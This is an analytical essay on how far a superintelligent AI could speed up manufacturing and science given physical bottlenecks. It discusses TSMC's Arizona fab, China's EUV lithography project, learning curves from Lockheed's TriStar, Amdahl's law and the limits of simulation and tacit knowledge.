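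The fab began volume production in late 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026), so the company just about kept to its original date. That October Rick Cassidy, head of its American business, said the yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. Outsiders could not check this company figure, which came from early production, but later results make it believable. Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) reports that the fab was contributing to profits by July 2026, and AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) gives the scale of its work for Apple alone.

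TSMC transferred the know-how for a very advanced factory across the Pacific within about four years, and construction took up much of that time. Tacit knowledge is therefore a much smaller obstacle when the people who have it want to pass it on, but the project does not show that written instructions would have been enough, because TSMC relied largely on moving people in both directions.

Much of the remaining difficulty came from permits, regulation and the price of chemicals rather than a lack of know-how. C. C. Wei, Liu's successor, said in January 2025 that permits took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. Local rules did not cover much of what a fab does, so TSMC spent $35 million helping to write about 18,000 new ones. Chemicals cost so much more in the United States that TSMC shipped sulphuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and trucked it from there. Money was available, partly for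 political reasons, and the American government offered up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans for the first three fabs.

TSMC's American plants are still several years behind its plants in Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*, the company has applied for a tax break on a possible site in Texas that would start making 2-nanometre-class chips in 2031, six years after Taiwan did. This gap is weak evidence of how slowly skills transfer, because TSMC chooses where to introduce each generation of chips, and Taiwan has debated limits on how advanced the company's overseas plants may be.

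More intelligence would help most with the shortage of trained staff. If an AI system could learn the work of a process engineer in Taiwan, TSMC could run a copy of the system in Phoenix the same day instead of sending recruits abroad for a year. Such a system could also prepare permit applications and draft rules very quickly, though officials would still have to approve them. TSMC would still need pipefitters and electricians, whose shortage Liu had blamed for the delay, and it would still have to put up the building and wait for equipment.

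### China's extreme ultraviolet machine

A single company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print circuits at TSMC's most advanced fabs. They use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows finer patterns. The United States began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to block sales to China, so China has never been able to buy one and is trying to build its own.

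Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) gives the fullest account of China's attempt to build a chipmaking machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light, like ASML's. Most of the account comes from two anonymous people with knowledge of the project. A team in Shenzhen finished a prototype early in 2025. In this kind of machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turns them into plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius. The plasma gives off the light, which mirrors focus. ASML's machine is about as big as a school bus. After failing to match that size, the Shenzhen team made its prototype many times larger to get more power, and it fills nearly a whole factory floor. It had produced extreme ultraviolet light but no working chips at the time of the report. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project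 thought 2030 was more realistic.

The project got much of its know-how by hiring people who had it, including recently retired Chinese-born engineers from ASML, who worked under false names. China's wider drive to bring back chip experts offered signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Reuters' sources believed that reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. To create a record of its own, the project also has about 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together while a camera films each desk. They earn a bonus when they succeed.

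These engineers could not bring ASML's suppliers with them. The prototype falls short mainly because the team has struggled to obtain optics like those that the German company Carl Zeiss makes for ASML. Zeiss says the mirrors take months to produce. The Chinese team has taken parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the buyer. A Chinese research institute has made progress with replacement optics, but they still need a lot of work. The effect of lacking suppliers is hard to separate from the effect of export controls. If the controls ended, Chinese chipmakers could order finished machines for around $250 million each and would not need to know how to make the mirrors, which TSMC does not make either.

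News from 2026 suggests steady progress, with the newest technology furthest behind. State-owned SMEE says its machines of an older type have helped make more than 10 million wafers, though this is a maker's claim in a state newspaper (Global Times, *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*). In July a Shanghai company began producing immersion machines, which use ordinary deep ultraviolet light with a layer of water under the lens. It planned to make about five in 2026 and twenty in 2027 (The Standard, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, 2026). James compared the five with ASML's 130 and noted in August that the EUV prototype had still made no chips (*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026).

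In the autumn a start-up called Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source with a claimed output of 15 watts, though it was switched off. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares this with the output of an early ASML system in 2012, about 11 watts, but notes that the Chinese figure probably refers to light leaving the plasma, before the mirrors have absorbed much of it. ASML's later machines started at 125 watts or more, which was still too little for mass production. Langdao Silex expects to need another three to five years to bring its source to market.

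ASML took eighteen years to get from its first working prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. If the Chinese team meets either of its target dates, it will have gone from prototype to working chips in three to five years. The two periods are not quite comparable, because producing a few working chips is much easier than building a machine that a fab can run day and night. Still, China knows that the method works and has some of the people who made it work. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer and now an industry analyst, told Reuters that the project was no doubt feasible and that the question was how long it would take.

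A superintelligence working on the Chinese side could do much of what the recruited engineers and the graduates do now. It could probably infer what most of the salvaged parts were for, and it might design a better light source or optics that are easier to manufacture. But someone would still have to make the mirrors, at first on less accurate equipment than Zeiss's, then measure their errors and try again. Each set would take months.

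## How much know-how comes only from production?

The Chinese engineers will probably have to make many poor mirrors before they make good ones. For most manufacturers, the first units of a new product are expensive and often faulty, and later ones cost less even if the drawings stay the same. If some know-how comes only from making a product, a superintelligence would have to make it too. The delay would depend on how many units it needed to make and how long each took.

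### Wright's law

In 1936 T. P. Wright reported that the labour, materials and overheads needed to build an aeroplane fell as the maker built more of them. Economists call this regular fall a learning curve or experience curve. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives the name Wright's law to its usual mathematical form, a power law:

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b).

Here n is cumulative output, the number of units ever made. C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost of the nth, and b measures how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of cumulative output cuts the unit cost by the fraction 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. Engineers adopted 20 per cent as a rule of thumb for aircraft based on Wright's figures, which makes b about 0.32.

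Suppose manufacturers have made 10,000 robots of some kind and raise that total to 10 million, which is about ten doublings. If the unit cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling, it drops to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of its starting level, so a $100,000 robot would end up costing about $11,000. Each further saving takes far more production than the last, and to halve the cost again, manufacturers would have to increase their cumulative output more than eightfold. Some forecasters use curves like this to project how fast robots could multiply.

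### Does making more cause the fall in cost?

The usual explanation is that a firm gains experience as it produces and uses it to improve the product or the process, which cuts costs. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) distinguishes the plot of cost against output from the hypothesis that the relationship follows a power law. Even a perfect fit to the power law would not prove that output caused the savings.

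One reason is that costs might simply fall with time. Suppose cumulative output grows by a steady percentage g each year, while unit cost falls by a steady percentage m for some unrelated reason, such as better materials from another industry. For small percentages, the data will then fit Wright's law with b roughly equal to m/g, even if nobody in the factory has learned anything. Sahal pointed this out in 1979. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the problem is common in practice, because cumulative output usually grows at a fairly steady rate, which makes predictions based on output much the same as predictions based on time.

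If a superintelligence sped up production, costs would fall faster under Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative output, than if they depended only on time. Suppose a product's cumulative output doubles every two years and its cost falls 20 per cent over the same period. If its makers start to double cumulative output every three months, Wright's law predicts that after a year the cost will be 41 per cent of what it was, compared with 89 per cent if cost depends only on time.

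Lower costs can also increase production, since a cheaper product sells better. Or investment may cause both. Jovanovic (1995) notes that much of what looks like learning by doing comes from money spent at the outset on training, extra engineers and getting new equipment to run properly. He still thinks the many real cases and experiments leave a strong impression that learning by doing matters a lot, with gains ranging from a few per cent for some individual tasks to tenfold in group work such as assembling airframes.

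The Liberty ships are a well-known case in which investment makes it harder to measure how much was learned from production. American yards built these cargo ships in large numbers during the Second World War, and output per worker rose rapidly as the yards gained experience. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used records in the National Archives to find out what the yards had spent on plant and equipment. His estimate of the rate of learning depended on whether he counted this spending. The records also suggested that part of the gain came from building worse ships. A superintelligence could not get the benefit of new cranes and workshops by learning faster, though it might plan them better and have them in place from the start.

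To separate the effect of output from the effect of time, researchers need a product whose output rose and fell sharply, preferably for reasons outside the maker's control. The Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner, nearly meets these conditions.

### How Lockheed lost its experience

Lockheed built 250 TriStars between 1970 and 1984. The market was very unstable, and output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year. For *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard obtained Lockheed's figures for the hours of direct labour that went into each aircraft. The figures leave out major parts bought from subcontractors, such as the wings.

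At first production followed an ordinary learning curve, with the labour needed per aircraft falling about 30 per cent each time cumulative output doubled. The 112th aircraft, built in the fifth year, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Then the hours began to rise, and they reached a second peak with the 181st aircraft, finished in March 1980. A simple learning curve cannot explain this rise, because it depends only on cumulative output, which never falls.

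Benkard's explanation is that Lockheed gradually lost its experience. The company laid off workers when orders fell and often could not rehire them when orders recovered. A union agreement made the loss worse by letting senior workers move into better jobs as they opened up and displace junior colleagues during layoffs. One vacancy could lead to as many as ten people changing jobs, and many of them had to be retrained. Some workers may also have forgotten parts of their work, since a single assembly could take four weeks and a worker might rarely repeat a task.

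He therefore replaced cumulative output with a stock of experience, E, that shrinks every month unless new production tops it up:

E(t) = δ × E(t − 1) + q(t − 1),

where q is the number of aircraft built in a month and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. His best estimate of δ was 0.96. Over twelve months that leaves 0.96¹², or 61 per cent, so Lockheed lost well over a third of its existing experience every year. If output stays constant, E eventually settles at q/(1 − δ), which is 25 months' worth of production. After that, building more aircraft at the same pace no longer reduces the labour each one takes.

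This model fits both the fall in hours and the later rise. It also gives fairly good evidence that production itself caused the learning. Benkard separated the effect of output from the effect of Lockheed's own efficiency by using changes in world income and the price of oil, which affected demand for airliners but were outside Lockheed's control. Once he allowed for forgetting, the passage of time had almost no effect of its own. He also found that neither a strike in 1977 nor the cost of changing the pace of work explained the rise in hours.

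Experience did not carry over fully even between versions of the same aircraft. In 1978 Lockheed began making a TriStar with a shorter fuselage on the same production line, and Benkard estimates that about 70 per cent of the experience from one version was useful for the other. The first aircraft of the new version took about 25 per cent more labour than another of the old version would have. A superintelligence that kept redesigning its robots would face the same setback each time, and would have to decide whether the better design justified it.

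### Workers or the plant?

Other studies disagree about how fast organisations forget. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) concluded from wartime shipbuilding that knowledge gained through production is lost rapidly, even faster than at Lockheed. But *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) repeated the exercise with better data, allowing for changes in what the yards were building, and found much lower rates of forgetting, possibly zero. The shipyards are therefore weak evidence for rapid forgetting, and Lockheed, with its unusual union agreement, may have been an extreme case.

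Forgetting should also matter less where a firm doesn't rely on its workers' memories. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) followed learning at the hundreds of processes along a car plant's assembly line. Workers were an important channel for learning, but most of the knowledge did not stay with them. The plant had systems for measuring and improving productivity. For example, a worker might notice that a part was hard to fit, and an engineer might then change the tool or the procedure. Anyone who later did the job would benefit, even if they had never heard of the problem.

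A chip plant is probably more like the car plant than like Lockheed in this respect. Benkard observes that in semiconductors and chemicals most learning comes from engineers who study the output and keep making small changes to the process, while in aircraft and ships it comes mainly from workers repeating their tasks. An AI system installed in a chip plant could read the settings produced by years of such changes, but at Lockheed it would have had to learn from the workers.

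Robots would largely remove the problem of forgetting, because their owner could store what one robot had learned and copy it to the rest. How much this helped would depend on how output changed over time. It would have helped a great deal at Lockheed, where output kept rising and falling. It would help less in an industry whose output doubles every year, because most experience there is recent. With Benkard's value of δ, the experience a firm retained would stay at about 60 per cent of everything it had learned, which would put it less than one doubling behind a firm that lost none.

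### A head start or a steeper curve

Suppose a superintelligence takes over robot production once people have made 10,000 robots, and learns ten times as much from each new one as they did. Ten times as much experience is equivalent to log₂ 10, or about 3.3, extra doublings. If each doubling lowers the cost by 20 per cent, the extra doublings cut it by about half. This cut happens only once, and afterwards the cost keeps falling by 20 per cent per doubling, as it would have with human engineers.

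Alternatively, greater intelligence might raise the learning rate itself, say from 20 to 40 per cent. The table compares the two cases with ordinary human learning, showing unit cost as a percentage of the cost at 10,000 robots.

| Robots made so far | Human learning, 20% per doubling | Ten times as much learned per new robot | Steeper curve, 40% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 80 | 46 | 60 |
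| 100,000 | 48 | 23 | 18 |
| 1 million | 23 | 11 | 3.4 |
| 10 million | 11 | 5.2 | 0.6 |

Learning more from each robot helps most at the beginning. After making its first 10,000 robots, the superintelligence has cut the unit cost to a level that human engineers would reach only after making more than 100,000. The steeper curve gives a still lower unit cost before output has grown tenfold, and at 10 million robots that cost is about an eighth as high.

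There is some evidence that learning rates can differ. Alchian found a different rate for each of 22 types of American military aircraft from the Second World War. Benkard suspects that some of these differences are only apparent, because the makers built at different speeds and had different amounts of relevant experience from earlier aircraft. In his own study, a simple curve fitted to all the TriStars gives a learning rate of 18 per cent, but once he allows for forgetting and for the different versions, labour falls by 36 per cent for each doubling of the experience that Lockheed still had. If his model is right, a company that learned as Lockheed did but forgot nothing would have had a much steeper curve over the whole run. None of these studies compares more and less capable engineers making the same product, which would be the most relevant comparison for a superintelligence.

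A permanently steeper curve is also a stronger assumption than it looks. Human engineers learning at the ordinary rate would have to make about 74 billion robots to reach the cost in the last row of the table. The superintelligence would therefore be learning more than 7,000 times as much from each robot, averaged over the whole run, and its advantage would keep growing. If costs follow a power law because the easy improvements come first and each later one takes more work to find, a faster learner would make the same improvements sooner, but they would still get harder to find at the same rate, which favours assuming a head start over a steeper curve.

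But engineers with a good theory sometimes skip the list, as the builders of the TEA laser might have done with its electrodes. People may also become unable to improve a design further, however many units they make. If a superintelligence could keep improving it, its advantage would grow with output and look like a steeper curve. A head start seems the safer assumption for a product that human engineers already understand well, and a steeper curve is more plausible where they still rely on trial and error.

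The cost of materials and energy limits how much skill in assembly can save. If metals, magnets and electricity make up 5 per cent of the original cost of a robot, no amount of skill in assembly can bring the total below that 5 per cent. To go lower, the superintelligence would have to use less of these inputs or make them cheaper, and making them cheaper would mean improving mines, smelters and power plants.

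Learning more from each unit does not make the unit quicker to build, either. If Lockheed had learned ten times as much from every TriStar and forgotten nothing, it would have reached its lowest labour figure at around the twelfth aircraft instead of the 112th. But each aircraft took 7 to 15 months to build, so work on several of those twelve would probably have begun before the first was finished. Lockheed could have applied lessons from the early stages straight away, but lessons from final assembly and flight tests would have come too late for some of those aircraft.

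## How far can thinking and simulation replace experiments?

Lockheed built more than a hundred TriStars before it reached its lowest labour per aircraft. An engineer who could foresee the lessons from building them could have skipped much of the learning curve. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in late 2008 that such foresight has narrow limits, however intelligent the thinker. His critics reply that a more intelligent thinker needs fewer experiments.

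### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

In *Thinkism*, Kelly accepts that machines will probably become more intelligent than people, quite possibly before 2045, but he disagrees with what some people expect to happen next. He quotes a scenario in which a new superintelligence solves protein folding within hours, emails orders to laboratories that make proteins, and has the parts for molecular machines two days later. Kelly expects "not much" to happen the day after such an AI appears.

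He thinks the scenario rests on confusing intelligence with work. Nobody can discover how cells age by reading the existing literature, because it lacks the necessary data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a cleverer biologist cannot speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulation does not remove the problem, in his view, because someone still has to check the simulation against the real process, which runs no faster than before.

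This is a good argument against instant results. But Kelly also makes a much stronger claim, that his readers need not worry about the Singularity (runaway technological progress driven by self-improving AI) in their lifetimes. To support it, he would have to estimate how many experiments the important problems need and how long each one takes, and he estimates neither. He expects AI to speed up science but does not say by how much.

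Kelly adds in *The Thinkism Fallacy*, another post on The Technium, that solving problems takes imagination and perseverance as well as intelligence, and that people can supply these. This matters less for a superintelligence, which would have plenty of both. His points about data and time are stronger.

### What faster thinking can save

Suppose thinking takes up a fraction p of a project's time, and an AI system does it s times faster. If the physical work takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

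S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. In a ten-year project with six years of thinking and four of physical work, p is 0.6. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, assumes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At 10 times human speed, the project would go 2.2 times as fast, and at 100 times, just under 2.5 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thought could not speed it up more than 2.5 times, because the four years of physical work would remain.

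Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to be extremely dangerous, accept this reasoning up to a point. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they illustrate it with a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which are spent on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, also a speed-up of 2.5, and 60 of those minutes are spent in the shop. But they argue that a superintelligence could shorten the time in the shop too.

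If better choices reduce the physical work by a factor of k, the formula becomes

S = 1/((1 − p)/k + p/s).

Cutting the four years by two-thirds raises the limit from 2.5 to 7.5. The table shows how many years the ten-year project would take.

| Speed of thinking | Four years of physical work | Physical work cut to a third | Physical work cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | 7.3 | 6.4 |
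| 10 times human | 4.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 100 times human | 4.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

Once thinking is 10 or 100 times faster, speeding it up further saves little time, so nearly all the remaining gain has to come from k. Kelly's argument implies that k stays small for the problems people care about most, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be large.

The formula overstates how much faster thinking would shorten most real projects. It assumes that thinking and physical work alternate, but people usually plan the next test while the current one is running. Speeding up thinking that already happens during a test does not finish the project any sooner.

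### Fewer and better experiments

*Think Twice* (2013), a direct reply to Kelly, lists four ways to get through experiments sooner: run each one faster, run it more efficiently, run many in parallel, and choose the most useful ones. It suggests that a higher intelligence might learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser one would from a thousand. That would make k as high as 100 and cut four years of consecutive tests to about two weeks, but the reply gives no evidence for the ratio.

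A hypothetical fault in a chip plant shows where such gains could come from. A company has copied a production line, and the copy makes bad chips because of one of 128 small differences from the original. The engineers can correct any of the differences for a trial batch, but each batch takes two months. If they correct one difference at a time, they may need 127 batches, or 21 years. If they correct half of the differences at once, they can see from the result which half contains the cause. By continuing to halve the remaining differences, they can find it in seven batches, or 14 months.

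The engineers can find the culprit even faster, in two months, if the line can handle seven different batches at once. They number the differences from 0 to 127 in binary, which takes seven digits. In the first batch they correct every difference whose first digit is 1, in the second every difference whose second digit is 1, and so on. The batches that come out well show which digits of the culprit's number are 1. Yudkowsky and Soares have this sort of trade in mind when they write that a fast thinker can use complicated tests whose results are hard to untangle.

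Finding the fault in this example takes at least two months, the length of one batch. A test that can only pass or fail at best halves the number of equally likely suspects, so finding one among N also takes at least log₂ N tests. If the fault occurs only when two of the differences are combined, there are 8,128 possible pairs and the minimum rises from seven tests to thirteen. A superintelligence could need fewer tests if it already knew enough to rule out most of the suspects, or if it measured the wafers at every stage instead of waiting to see whether the chips worked. Human engineers also know how to halve the suspects with each test, so its advantage over them would be much smaller than the gap between 21 years and two months.

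People can infer a lot from a little data if they have relevant prior knowledge. *Think Twice* describes a study in which half the participants recognised a portrait of Napoleon from a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, about 168 bits of information. They could do this because they already knew his face. Someone who had never seen him could learn very little about his appearance from the same picture. Similarly, a system that had seen the logs of a thousand chip lines might identify a familiar fault from one odd reading, but would probably need more data to identify a new one.

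### Learning from records and from theory

Some of the necessary data may already exist. Bill Hibbard had argued that AI would have to learn slowly because knowledge requires interaction with the world. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) points out that learners can also get feedback from records. Chess players study grandmasters' games by guessing each move before looking at it, and a machine could study many games this way at once. An AI system could learn from old experiments in the same way, predicting each result and then checking it.

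Protein folding, which an AI solves within hours in the scenario Kelly quoted, shows how well computation can replace experiments. The AI system AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, which often saves biologists the work of measuring it. But AlphaFold learned to do this from shapes that biologists had measured over several decades, so it needed many experiments of the same kind as the ones it has replaced.

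Few industrial techniques have such a complete record. Published papers mostly report what worked, and the TEA laser's builders left out much of even that. A chipmaker's archive of failed batches would be far more useful, if the system could access it. Sotala accepts that physics would probably need new experiments. He expects a system to start with subjects that need few, such as mathematics and software security, and thinks these alone might make it very capable. That is a reasonable answer to Hibbard's argument about learning, but a system that had mastered mathematics and software would still have to run tests to make a new kind of chip.

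Yudkowsky and Soares think that theory can also replace experiments more than people expect. They say that eight years passed before astronomers tested Einstein's general relativity on new data, by measuring how far the sun bent starlight during the eclipse of 1919. They argue that careful thinkers did not have to wait for that test, because the theory already explained a feature of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong.

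The dates need correcting, because eight years before the eclipse Einstein had only a preliminary calculation, which gave half the right amount of bending. He corrected it in 1915 by completing the theory, without waiting for an eclipse, which helps their argument. But general relativity is an unusually favourable case, because it has almost no quantities that a physicist can adjust to fit the data, and astronomers had already measured the planets' orbits very precisely. In Amodei's less encouraging example, today's particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He is not sure that superintelligence would help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. A process engineer whose production line has hundreds of unmeasured quantities is usually closer to their position than to Einstein's.

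Yudkowsky and Soares also describe how people respond when tests are slow or expensive. Software engineers can try a change cheaply, so they release things that don't quite work and then fix them. Designers of space probes can't do this, so they think for much longer beforehand and include instruments they can later use for experiments they haven't thought of yet. Designers who are unsure which of two theories is right can sometimes build a device that works either way. This is evidence that thought can substitute for tests, though probes are also extremely expensive, partly because their designers must guard against so much they cannot test.

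Yudkowsky and Soares's largest example is the Human Genome Project, which was expected to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. If they had started with those methods and equipment, most of the mapping might have taken about two years. But we can't estimate how much time a superintelligence would have saved without knowing how much of the previous eleven years went into developing ideas and how much into building and testing machines, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not separate the two.

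### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei suggests asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. The idea comes from economics, where the marginal return to something is the benefit of having a bit more of it while everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei rejects both the view that superintelligence would transform the world in days and the view that it would add very little.

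Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" lists five things that could hold back a very intelligent system. First, cells, animals, hardware and materials all work at their own speeds, and experiments often have to follow one another. Second, data may be missing, as in particle physics. Third, some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict well. Fourth, people impose constraints through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Fifth, physical laws set some absolute limits, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The list does not include tacit knowledge, though much tacit knowledge could count as missing data.

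Amodei expects most of these limits to weaken with time. An AI system that has to wait for animal experiments at first might later develop a way to get the same information from cells in a dish. In the formula, k would start low and rise as the system improved its tools. He thinks this could happen quickly in biology, where he once worked. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in the field. He also thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

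He gives several reasons. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck or long searches. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. Some came later than they needed to. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. *Think Twice* makes the same point about the hot-air balloon, which nobody is known to have flown before 1783, although the Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials.

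The balloon is a better example than CRISPR, because part of CRISPR's 25 years went on experiments to find out what the system did in bacteria and which of its proteins cut DNA. A cleverer biologist in the 1980s could not have skipped to the end. Discoveries that look overdue in hindsight are also little help in estimating how many others were waiting for data. Amodei's tenfold figure is an informed guess by someone with a commercial interest in AI. Even if it is right, it applies to research tools, and he expects trials in people to remain slow for longer.

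### What limits simulation

A system that could accurately simulate a chip production line or a new alloy could run thousands of trials without physical experiments. Chaos, the amount of computing required and missing measurements all limit this, to different degrees.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use the weather as their main example. Large simulations predict it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than the historical averages for the place. If e is the error at the start, L is the largest error that still leaves a useful forecast, and errors double every d days, the forecast lasts for

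T = d × log₂(L/e).

If errors double every day and start at a thousandth of the tolerable size, a forecast is good for about ten days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend that to twenty days, and a million times more accurate only to thirty. Quantum effects also make some uncertainty unavoidable at the scale of atoms, and Heninger and Johnson point out that chaos can magnify it to everyday size surprisingly quickly.

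Chaos does limit prediction, but it restricts manufacturing less than it might seem to. Engineers often need only the averages of a chaotic process, such as the drag that turbulent air exerts on a wing, and Heninger and Johnson agree that averages are often predictable. In some systems, though, even the averages change unpredictably. Engineers also choose processes that tolerate small disturbances, and use sensors to detect and correct the rest. Chaos would be a much greater obstacle to predicting what a particular person will do in a year's time. More experiments would not remove the limit either, so chaos does little to support Kelly's claim that experiments are indispensable.

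The amount of computation needed is a greater problem for new materials. Quantum mechanics describes how atoms bond, but an exact description of n particles with two possible states each can take 2ⁿ numbers. For 50 particles that is about a million billion numbers, and for 300 it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations. With the most common one, density functional theory, computing time typically grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so a sample ten times larger takes about a thousand times as long. Simulating how atoms move means repeating the calculation for roughly every femtosecond, or about a million billion times for one second of a reaction, and a manufacturing step such as baking a wafer can take an hour.

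Better algorithms could help a lot. Chemists already train AI models to reproduce the results of quantum calculations with a small fraction of the computation. A superintelligence would presumably do this better and know when a cruder model was good enough. But a model trained on approximate calculations also reproduces their errors, and someone has to find those errors by comparing the predictions with measurements.

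Even a perfect simulation would need an accurate description of the materials involved. The old process for making Fogbank, the nuclear warhead material, depended on an impurity that nobody had noticed, so a simulation of the official recipe would have predicted failure without showing what was missing. The Glasgow physicists spent three weeks trying twenty suspensions on a poor piece of sapphire, and they could not have learned from even a perfect theory of sapphire that this particular piece was flawed. In both cases, a suitable measurement might have found the problem faster than repeated trials did. A superintelligence would probably be good at guessing what to measure, but it would still need the instruments and the samples.

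### From mathematics to automated laboratories

Mathematics is close to the extreme case in which p equals 1, because a mathematician needs no laboratory. In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems maintained by the research institute Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. Epoch had since corrected the set and removed some problems, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections cannot account for most of the rise. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned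 that results without such proofs could contain errors.

Most ideas in biology cannot be checked that way. Suppose a group of biologists studies an enzyme for four years and shares its findings with an AI system, which then works out what the enzyme does. The system may have drawn a valuable conclusion that the group missed, but its success would not be evidence that AI can do without such laboratory work. Any estimate of how quickly AI makes such discoveries would have to include the four years.

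Automated laboratories are meant to speed up the experiments themselves. Pharmaceutical researchers have long used robots to test large numbers of chemicals in parallel, and *Think Twice* cites this as proof that experiments need not be limited to the speed of manual work. Amodei imagines AI systems both running such equipment and directing human researchers. A laboratory that runs all 168 hours of the week operates for about four times as long as one that keeps a 40-hour week, even without more machines.

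Identifying what a robot has made can be harder than making it. A furnace that heats mixed powders may produce a new compound or a slightly disordered version of a known one, and the two can produce similar X-ray patterns. For reasons like this, chemists have disputed some automated laboratories' claims to have made new materials. Better analysis would help identify the product, and it needs no extra furnace time if the measurements are good enough. But it would not shorten the heating. If a recipe needs four days in the furnace and each attempt depends on the last, ten attempts take at least forty days.

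## Can AI systems acquire tacit knowledge?

In Cotra and Lee's discussion, Timothy B. Lee says that if everyone who works in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things the textbooks don't cover, such as which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine. Lee thinks much of the economy depends on people like this, so AI systems that tried to run it alone might not know enough.

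Ajeya Cotra replies that she expects companies to have trained AI systems on this work by then, because automating it would be profitable. She also expects AI systems to get much better at learning unfamiliar tasks, so that a system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee is not sure that automating a fab would be so profitable. He assumes that fabs have already automated most routine tasks, so replacing the remaining staff would save their salaries but might not speed up production. Clara Collier, who interviewed them both, answers that a shortage of trained people is one of the limits on new American fabs. Lee agrees that being able to build more fabs would be profitable.

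Collier also points out that chipmaking relies on many other products, such as ores and machine parts, and that companies have less reason to automate the production of some of them. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of that work. But a firm of ten people that makes one valve for one kind of pump may never earn enough to justify training an AI system on its techniques. A superintelligence that needed the valve would have to ask the firm's workers or work out the techniques itself.

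Lee's scenario is harsher than the one a superintelligence would probably face, because the staff vanish before anyone can learn from them. While people are still at work, an AI system can piece together their know-how from text, study records of what they do, practise the job, or talk to them. These methods give it access to different parts of what Collins calls relational knowledge (which people could state but haven't), somatic knowledge (which depends on the body) and collective knowledge (which people get by belonging to a group).

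### Piecing it together from text

Parts of a trick that no manual explains may still appear in forum complaints or thesis footnotes. A language model is trained on far more of this text than any person could read, and may be able to combine the parts. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) predicted that AI laboratory assistants could help with undocumented adjustments that people can put into words, and with knowledge from combining several specialities, but would have little effect on muscle memory, such as the feel of a pipette. In Collins's terms, text would mainly supply relational knowledge.

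The Virology Capabilities Test measures some tacit knowledge. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover practical laboratory methods and finding out why an experiment has gone wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model in the test's original 2025 study did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities.

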